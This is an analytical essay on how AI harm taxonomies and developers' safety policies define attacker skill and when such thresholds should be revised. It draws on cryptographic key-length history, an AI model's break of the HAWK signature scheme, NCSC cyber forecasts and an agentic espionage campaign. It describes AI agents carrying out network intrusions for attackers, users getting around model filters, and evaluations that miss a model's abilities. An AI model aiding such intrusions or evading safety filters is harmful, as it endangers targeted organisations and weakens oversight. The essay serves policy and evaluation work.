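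The MIT repository includes both editions of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to prompts about a fixed list of hazards. Version 0.5, released in 2024, had 13 hazard categories, with tests for seven of them, and version 1.0 has 12. Elections had their own category in version 0.5, but version 1.0 puts them under specialised advice, together with health, law and finance. The MIT team's coding reflects this change, with a risk of large-scale disinformation recorded for version 0.5 but not for version 1.0.

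Replacing the whole list forces MLCommons to reconsider every category, which MIT's method never does. But it also means that a chatbot's overall results under the two versions aren't comparable. Version 0.5 distinguished between typical, malicious and vulnerable users. "Malicious" describes users' intentions but not their abilities. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice on weapons fails the test whether or not the person asking could follow it.

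| Collection | Maintainer | What a new version changes | Old entries | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | MIT and the University of Queensland | Adds documents and their risks, occasionally a subdomain | Stay as they are; no published routine for rechecking them | Human or AI, intentional or not |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | Adds and edits techniques and case studies | MITRE can upgrade the maturity label | Named in some case studies; no skill level |
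| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Incidents arrive continuously; each taxonomy changes separately | Groups can reclassify them under a new taxonomy | Described in some reports; no skill level in MIT's classification |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Replaces the list of hazards and the tests | MLCommons reconsiders all of them | Malicious users in version 0.5; no skill level |

### The case for leaving skill out

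Slattery and colleagues don't argue against a skill field, but their reasons for other decisions would also apply to one, and some of those reasons are good.

Quotations don't need updating, because it will always be true that Weidinger and colleagues predicted AI-assisted malware in 2022. A rating of the skill that malware requires, however, could be wrong within months. The MIT team managed two updates in 2025 and couldn't keep such ratings current across 1,725 risks. CAPEC's skill ratings went out of date when its maintainers stopped checking them, and a wrong rating may well be worse than none. The MIT team has promised to state on the website if the repository becomes a static archive, a notice that CAPEC's users didn't get.

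Simple fields are also easier to apply consistently. The first draft of the causal taxonomy had up to five options per field. Coders found "unclear" easy to confuse with "unintentional" and struggled to decide what counted as a cause, so the team renamed both. It later cut every field to three options, because most risks that were clearly described fitted one of two. Skill would be harder to code than any of these fields, especially from sources that barely mention it. The simple fields may be reliable, but the team hasn't tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes, and since Version 2 one person has done both the extraction and the coding.

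The best reason for a repository not to record how skilled an attacker must be is probably that it covers a wide range of risks, and the question makes little sense for most of them. Only about 23% of the coded risks are both human-caused and intentional. The rest include the electricity that data centres use and medical systems that make mistakes.

### What policy users lose

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist and that regulators use the repository to clarify vague terms such as "high-risk". It works well as a checklist because it reminds people of harms they might have overlooked, but using it to clarify regulatory terms is riskier.

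A regulator may want to know whether developers should test if their models help novices carry out cyberattacks. The repository shows that 60% of the documents mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, but that figure only measures how many authors chose to include the subject. It would rise if a few more academics published lists that mentioned hacking, while a new model that let untrained people break into company networks would not by itself change it.

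Asking for one skill rating per subdomain wouldn't solve the regulator's problem, because this subdomain includes both malware and biological weapons, and a single rating would mislead people about at least one of them. AI already does much of the work of writing malware, but on the biological side, novices in the largest laboratory trial did no better with AI than with a search engine.

The maintainers could leave the quotations unchanged and put attacker thresholds in a separate table, with one record per harm in the format recommended earlier for taxonomy entries. Each quotation would link to the record for its harm. The cyberattack and weapons subdomain contains about 5% of the risks, or roughly 80 entries, but many of them probably describe the same few harms, so there might be only a dozen or two records to maintain. When a new model made malware easier to write, the maintainers would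 change one record, and anyone who looked up the 2022 prediction would find the current threshold next to it.

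## Deciding when an entry must be revised

CAPEC's maintainers edited entries for years without revisiting the skill ratings, apparently because nothing required them to. A trigger is an event or result, named in advance, that requires maintainers to review an entry. They may confirm the old value and change only the date of the last check.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
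|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Slow changes, and entries that everyone has forgotten | Anything that happens just after a review | A few hours per entry |
| Test result | A new ability, often before attackers use it | Abilities that nobody tested for or that the testers failed to bring out | Sometimes weeks of expert time to confirm the result |
| Real incident | What attackers can do against real defences | Attacks that nobody notices, and harms too severe to wait for | An investigation into who the attacker was and what AI added |
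| Fall in cost or wider release | More people gaining an ability that already exists | New methods, and harms whose hardest step isn't a matter of money | A price check, or a repeat of an existing test |

If triggers apply too often, maintainers will start confirming old values without checking them, so the wording of each trigger matters. "A new model has come out" would apply every few weeks, while "An agent has completed our practice network for under $500" would apply rarely, and maintainers would know which entry to open.

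### Pricing an attack in 1996

For decades, cryptographers have specified how long their attacker thresholds will remain valid. An attacker without the key to an encrypted message can try every possible key, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of possibilities. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, January 1996) listed attackers by budget, worked out what such a search would cost each of them, and recommended a key length that would still be safe 20 years later.

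They started with 40-bit keys, the longest that US rules generally allowed in exported mass-market software. There are 2⁴⁰ such keys, and on average an attacker has to try half of them, about 550 billion. A programmable chip that tested 30 million keys a second would take about five hours. Mounted on a card, the chip cost $400 and lasted three years, so each key cost eight cents to find.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government standard from the 1970s, used 56-bit keys. Those 16 bits beyond a 40-bit key multiply the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so the same card would need 38 years to find a key, at a cost of about $5,000. Buying more chips shortens the search without changing the cost per key. Custom-made chips were far cheaper per key, but only an attacker with a large budget could have them designed.

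| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds with custom chips | 75 bits |

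Blaze and colleagues then allowed for progress by assuming that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. Twenty years contain about 13 doublings, which they rounded up to 14. Each doubling cancels out one bit, so they added 14 to 75, which gives 89, and recommended at least 90.

Cryptographers can overestimate what attackers can do when they choose a key length, because a longer key takes little extra computing. Maintainers of a harm taxonomy can rarely overestimate so safely, because it may lead a developer to restrict a useful model.

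### What happened to DES

A scheduled review makes somebody look at an entry, but it doesn't ensure that they change it. The US government introduced the DES encryption standard in 1977 and stipulated a review every five years, according to *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*. Many people recognised from the start that DES keys would become too short before the end of the century, yet in 1996 Blaze and colleagues thought DES might still be the most widely used encryption standard.

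In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and used it to find a DES key in 56 hours. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* gives the machine's speed as 92 billion keys a second and says it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. The group was a little lucky, since an average search at that speed takes about 109 hours.

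The 1996 estimates for a similar budget were 19 days with programmable chips and three hours with custom ones, so the real machine's time fell between them. The custom-chip estimate was more than 30 times too fast, even before allowing for two and a half years of progress. The conclusion was still right, because an organisation with a few hundred thousand dollars could break DES in days.

The assumed rate of progress may also have been too fast. Blaze and colleagues mention a 1970s estimate that a machine able to find one DES key a day would cost about $20 million. Their figures for custom chips imply a price of about $40,000 in late 1995. Ignoring inflation, the price halved about every 27 months, rather than the assumed 18. This figure is rough because both prices are estimates for machines that nobody had built.

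### HAWK and the limits of a trend

All these calculations assume that an attacker must try keys one by one. Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers consider this assumption rash, because nobody can be certain that no faster attack on a cipher exists. Many cryptographers would have chosen keys at least twice as long as the calculated minimum.

Thirty years later, an AI model found a shortcut of about that size. NIST was considering HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, as a standard that would withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher supervising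 it had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 2²⁶ or about 67 million. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, an equivalent speedup would take 39 years. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the result. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and attacks on its larger versions are still impractical.

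No trend in hardware prices would have prompted a review of HAWK that month. Sudden breaks aren't new. Anthropic points out that an earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But a non-specialist can now look for such breaks with a model and a budget. The $100,000 was only the cost of discovery, and because Anthropic published demonstration code, the next person pays only to run the attack.

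HAWK supports using test results as triggers, but the same project produced a result that would probably have been a false alarm. Mythos Preview found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with 7 rounds instead of the full 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still completely impractical. If every improvement on a known attack triggered a review, this one would have led to a review that changed nothing, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. A better trigger would be an attack on the full cipher that some tier of attacker could carry out.

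Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. In its early attempts on AES, Claude concluded that there was nothing to find. It made progress only after a researcher wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

Research can also set off false alarms in incident triggers. The OECD's AI incident monitor logged the work on HAWK and AES in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), and noted that it had compromised no production systems. If a taxonomy's incident trigger relies on such a feed, its maintainers should first filter out events without a victim.

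### Working out a review-by date

Where money is the main barrier, maintainers can turn the 1996 reasoning into a date. Suppose an attack costs C today and the cost halves every h months. After t months it costs C × 2^(−t/h). The next tier of attackers can afford it once the cost has fallen by a factor of k, to C/k. This happens when 2^(t/h) = k, so the entry lasts

t = h × log₂(k) months.

Each budget in the 1996 table is 25 to 33 times the next smaller one. With k at 30 and h at 18 months, it takes about 88 months, a little over seven years, before the attacker with the next smaller budget can afford an attack.

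The AI agent described earlier can break into a company's network but uses $50,000 of computing to do it. Attackers in RAND's second tier have up to $10,000, so k is 5 and log₂(k) is 2.32. Those in the lowest tier have up to $1,000, so k is 50 and log₂(k) is 5.64.

| If the cost halves every | It reaches $10,000 after | It reaches $1,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42 months | 102 months |
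| 12 months | 28 months | 68 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 34 months |
| 3.6 months | 8 months | 20 months |

The time until an entry must be revised is proportional to h, the number of months the attack's cost takes to halve. If costs fall twice as fast as expected, the entry lasts half as long. A mistake in the starting cost matters less. If the attack costs $25,000 instead of $50,000, each date comes h months earlier. Maintainers should therefore put most of their effort into estimating h, and if they have only a range, they should use the shortest plausible value. If that value is too short, the result is an unnecessary review.

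They can estimate h by repeating the same test every few months with the cheapest setup that works, then dividing the time elapsed by log₂(old cost ÷ new cost). If the cost fell from $50,000 to $20,000 in six months, h would be 6 ÷ 1.32, or about four and a half months. The cost has to include failed attempts, so an agent that costs $500 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $5,000 per success.

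The maintainers should also work from the actual cost rather than the tier. An attack that costs $12,000 is in the same RAND tier as one that costs $50,000, but if its cost halves every six months, it would cost $10,000 in less than seven weeks.

The formula can't predict a new method such as the attack on HAWK, so its result is the latest acceptable date for a review, and other triggers may require an earlier one. The formula is also useless where the hardest step is something like practised laboratory skill, which has no price that halves.

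### Why yearly reviews are too slow

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold between yearly reviews, compared with about three and a half times at the earlier long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months.

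The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Annual forecasts can go out of date within months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the leading time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The new estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence of how far off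 the forecast was, but it was reason enough to revisit the forecast before December.

The 3.6 months shouldn't go into the formula as h, because task length is not attack cost. A time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, and a model that handles tasks twice as long may cost more to run. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, noted that in a separate OpenAI benchmark of paid software jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software.

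Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bottom row of the table above therefore shows only what would happen under the assumption that attack costs fall as fast as time horizons grow.

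Reviewing hacking entries every three months seems reasonable. An entry whose hardest step is physical can wait a year if a test trigger covers it in the meantime. A law or company policy may also set a review date.

### Ratings with an expiry date

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the next two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

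| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
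| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying out data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

A harm taxonomy could copy much of NCSC's approach. The ratings differ by attacker, have an end date and depend on a stated assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. NCSC said this assumption should be kept under review, which makes it almost a trigger for revision, but it didn't define what would count as a breakthrough. The ratings also cover only uplift, so they can't be used to set an attacker threshold.

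NCSC was right that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. Its ratings for moving through a network became the most outdated. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed two months before the forecast period ended, Claude did much of the work inside victims' networks for a state-sponsored group. The "Minimal" rating was too low for that group. The campaign provides no evidence about the "None" rating for novices, but Anthropic's study of banned accounts, most of which covers the same period, reports that AI can now carry out these steps for less sophisticated attackers. The novice rating was therefore probably out of date before it expired.

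In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rated fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks as "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would still be needed. The GTG-1002 campaign came to light six months later. People still made a few important decisions in it, so the forecast was strictly correct, but anyone who used it to estimate how many people such a campaign takes would have been badly wrong. By autumn 2026, Google was describing intrusions at machine speed by attackers using ARTEX and similar agent frameworks.

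Other parts of the 2025 assessment held up well. NCSC expected AI tools to reach more attackers and to speed up known methods more than create new ones, and it warned that "technical surprise is likely". NCSC also ties words such as "unlikely" to fixed probability ranges, so a single event can't prove a rating wrong.

NCSC replaced both assessments early. The second came out 15 months into the two-year period the first one covered, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, had replaced the second by November 2026. The next month NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, so even an assessment a few weeks old may need another look.

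Events that autumn also show how late an incident trigger can be. On 3 November, British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A maintainer who waited for that announcement would have started the review more than two months after the attacks began to increase.

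### When an ability becomes downloadable

The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. Maintainers can estimate when an ability will spread from how long downloadable models take to match closed ones.

If downloadable models are L months behind closed ones, maintainers should expect a downloadable model to gain an ability about L months after a closed model first shows it. They can prepare a test and draft the revised entry before then. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK became public in July 2026. If we assume that downloadable models are 6 to 12 months behind in this kind of work, anyone with enough hardware could start attempting similar research at some point between January and July 2027.

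The delay before downloadable models catch up with a closed model has to be measured for the ability in question, because a downloadable model may match the closed one on short programming tasks and still fail at long intrusions. The simplest method is to run the same test on each leading downloadable model and record when one reaches the closed model's earlier score.

Real attacks give a cruder estimate. GTG-1002 used a closed model and became public in November 2025, while NCSC dates the rise in attacks with agent frameworks to September 2026, ten months later. This gap does not measure L, because some of those later attackers were using resold access to closed models, and their attacks may have been easier than GTG-1002's. Still, the gap suggests that a maintainer who first sees an ability in a closed model may have less than a year to prepare.

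A large downloadable model that matches the ability still needs expensive hardware, which some attackers can't afford. The maintainers may therefore have to use the formula to work out a second date, when attackers with less money can run such a model.

### Raising a threshold without flipping it back and forth

Defences can make an attack harder again. Anthropic estimates that doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength, but would also remove much of the scheme's appeal. The hacking frameworks that NCSC describes are easy to detect in company networks, at least for now, and ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks NCSC has seen.

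A defence raises the threshold only where people use it. In its May 2025 assessment, NCSC expected AI to help defenders too, but it also expected a large proportion of systems not to keep pace with attackers. Maintainers should therefore raise a value only when most of the targets in the entry's definition have the new defence. If adoption is uneven, they can record separate routes for protected and unprotected targets. Some harms stay just as easy after defences improve. A longer encryption key protects new messages, but an attacker who has already copied old ones can still attack the shorter key that protected them.

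Hosted models can make a value flip back and forth. For example, a developer blocks a kind of misuse in March, attackers find a way around the block in April, and the developer closes that gap in May. Maintainers who followed every change would revise the entry three times, and companies that rely on it might have to change their safeguards each time.

Maintainers can keep an entry from switching back and forth by requiring stronger evidence to raise its skill requirement than to leave it unchanged. Suppose the required success rate is 10%, and 12 of 40 novices succeed with a hosted agent. This is clearly enough for the maintainers to lower the skill requirement to "novice". The developer then adds a filter, and 3 of 40 novices (7.5%) succeed in a new trial. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 20%, so the true rate could still be above 10%. The maintainers therefore keep the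 requirement at "novice" and add a note about the filter.

If none of the 40 people succeed, the upper end of the interval is about 9%, and the maintainers can consider raising the value. Before raising it, they should repeat the trial a few months later with people who are trying to get around the filter, and check that no other available model offers the same route. If they raise the value, they mark the route as closed instead of deleting it.

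This rule will sometimes leave an entry's value too low for several months, so developers will keep safeguards they could have relaxed. For a severe harm, that is usually better than relaxing them in the brief period after one way around a filter is blocked and before another is found. For a minor harm, such as low-value fraud, a single good trial may be enough to raise the value.

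## Writing attacker thresholds into safety policies and laws

Correcting an attacker threshold changes safeguards only if a safety policy or law depends on it. Frontier safety policies mostly describe attackers briefly, in the developer's own words, and AI laws barely describe them. The maintainers of a taxonomy could therefore revise an entry without any developer having to respond.

### How twelve developers described attackers

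Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The main ones are below.

| Developer and policy | Chemical and biological weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | A "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic, version 3.1, April 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
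| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, July 2024 | A "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, version 2.0, April 2026 | "low and moderate skill actors"; "high-skilled actors" | No person, only work that would take expert teams a month or more |
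| Microsoft, February 2025 | A "medium-skilled actor"; an expert with a PhD | From "a low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "novice" actors; "an expert" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes an attacker with "only introductory biology experience". Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker for either kind of harm. According to Zhang, makers of downloadable models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no descriptions.

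Companies label the same skill level differently. Anthropic describes someone with a science degree as having a "basic" background. OpenAI would probably call that person a "novice", a term it uses for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of medium skill. If a taxonomy entry changed from "expert" to "science graduate", the three companies would record the same change under different labels, and one of them might conclude that novices still couldn't cause the harm.

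Google DeepMind also uses its description to support a decision about security. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model, because theft takes a group at RAND's third tier, OC3. That argument weakens if an AI agent lets someone with few resources mount an OC3 operation, because the same person might then both steal the model and misuse it. DeepMind should therefore review its paragraph about biological weapons if the entry for model theft is revised.

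### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic has replaced the version that Zhang quotes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The lower threshold is met when a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them. This wording hasn't changed since version 3.1.

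The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and its definition of the attacker has changed twice in about 14 months. In March 2025, according to the policy's changelog, the attacker was a moderately resourced state programme. By version 3.1 it was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, it has been a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

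Anthropic says it made the May revision to better track "the threat model of concern." The new text is easier to test because it specifies a team's budget, its level of training and the skill it lacks. It is harder to tell whether the text is also stricter. A better-funded team needs less help from a model, which makes the threshold easier to cross, but replacing a world-leading specialist requires a very capable model.

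Anthropic applied both thresholds to models released in 2026. Zhang reports that in February Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes, and that it warned a clear answer might soon be impossible. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

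*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that in the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that cyber operations would "require significant investigation". Version 2.2, in May 2025, still listed the ability to automate sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that Anthropic still tests for hacking ability but has not committed to adding safeguards in response to any result.

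The changelog calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't explain the removal. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, so a company can act without a written threshold. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell what results would lead it to restrict a model again, or whether a fall in the attacker threshold for hacking would be one of them.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the rewrite as a whole: fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and one company can't keep the world safe by itself. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

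GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, partly accepts this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather companies were honest about their constraints than kept commitments they won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and the second risk is easier to guard against if a company has to publish exactly which attackers its new text no longer covers.

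### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, a model reached the High level for weapons if it enabled someone with basic training in the field to create a threat, or an expert to develop a novel one. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), High covers only novices creating known biological or chemical threats. The next level, Critical, covers experts developing threats that are both novel and highly dangerous. Neither level now covers a model that helps experts develop novel but less dangerous threats.

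OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, which had played no part in its decisions. It took out persuasion as well, because persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for removing persuasion unconvincing. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should still do its share of the work of resisting AI persuasion, even if society may have to do much of it.

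For hacking, version 2 defines its levels by what the model does. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. Neither definition specifies who the user is, but the Critical level implies that the user needs very little skill, since they only have to state a goal.

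*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High level was vague and that the Critical level sounded extremely high. It also argued that AI might give human hackers a huge boost before it automated anything, which the word "automating" would miss. The objection to High still holds, but a model reached Critical within 17 months.

That model was Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the framework and described new controls, including a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model was Critical, and released it two days later.

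Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it set out many of the safeguards in blog posts, and as of 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The safeguards may well have been good, but the written rules were out of date when OpenAI most needed them, because revising them took longer than training the model.

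Google DeepMind has moved furthest from defining thresholds by the type of attacker. In its first framework, from May 2024, a model reached one of the hacking thresholds if it enabled an amateur to carry out severe attacks. The second version, from February 2025, replaced that test with whether a model reduced the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks tenfold. In version 3.0, the test is whether the model's help with such attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale".

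A threshold based on expected harm measures what ultimately matters, and it can count both new attackers and existing ones who attack more often. It also requires evaluators to make more assumptions. They can recruit amateurs for a trial, but to calculate expected harm they need the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage from each success. A fall in the attacker threshold affects at least the first two, so DeepMind would need an up-to-date entry for that threshold even though its policy no longer mentions one.

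### How a moving baseline hides a growing total

Even a policy that describes the attacker perfectly can miss "risk creep" if it compares each new model only with the previous one. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at some attack without AI, each new model adds 3 percentage points, and the policy requires safeguards when a model adds at least 5. No release would trigger safeguards, even though the second would raise the success rate to 11%, 6 points above the rate without AI.

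| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over the best earlier model | Gain over the original 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |

No release requires safeguards when each is compared with the best earlier model, even though novices end up four times as likely to succeed. Using the original baseline instead would require safeguards for the second release. Maintainers of a taxonomy that requires a 10% success rate would also change their entry to "novice" at that release.

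Zhang describes a case in which the choice of baseline could have mattered. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Downloadable models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so comparing it with them would have shown almost no added risk. OpenAI's assessment still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

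### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its own safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

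There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can download a model that coaches novices through an attack, a filter on OpenAI's model stops few attackers but still hinders virologists and security testers. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. A company that bears such costs alone may lose customers to a less careful one, which would then have more influence over the technology. And because OpenAI has to announce the change, outsiders can at least object.

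The main weakness is that OpenAI assesses overall risk after the rival has already raised it, so every release in the example above would pass. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet when the rival has published its weights without effective safeguards. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the limit for all of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns of this kind of pressure and proposes common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit.

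The clause also doesn't distinguish between attackers. A downloadable model may need expensive hardware and someone who can set it up, while a hosted chatbot needs only an account. The rival's release may therefore have made OpenAI's safeguards pointless against a skilled group but left them fully effective against a lone novice. OpenAI should have to show, for each route in the relevant taxonomy entry, that the weakest attackers can use the rival's model. Otherwise, it could cite a lowered attacker threshold as a reason to remove safeguards that still hold back the attackers that threshold describes.

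Anthropic's policy also allows arguments based on what rivals have released, but makes them harder to use. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must approve the risk report. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of Anthropic's investors, must approve it too.

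### A baseline fixed at a date

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed baselines to decide whether a model has crossed some of their capability thresholds. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between those dates, so help that GPT-4 could already give counts as uplift under OpenAI's baseline but not Anthropic's.

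OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a baseline that partly moves to decide how much protection the model needs. Using both is defensible, but readers who notice only the 2021 date may think the whole policy uses that baseline.

As AI-free comparison groups become harder to maintain, so does measuring models against a fixed baseline. The practical solution is to keep the results of an early trial and repeat exactly the same task with new models. A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between models once they all exceed it, so developers need additional, higher levels.

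A policy that cites a taxonomy should probably use both the gain since a fixed date and the current attacker threshold. The gain since a fixed date shows whether AI as a whole has made a harm easier, which should decide whether safeguards are necessary. The threshold shows who can cause the harm now, which should decide whom the safeguards have to stop. The gain over the latest rival model is also worth publishing, but a small gain shouldn't be a reason to skip either decision.

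### What the laws fix

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by its outcome, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither figure depends on who the attacker is. SB 53 also lists ways a model might contribute, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but the list doesn't specify who receives the help.

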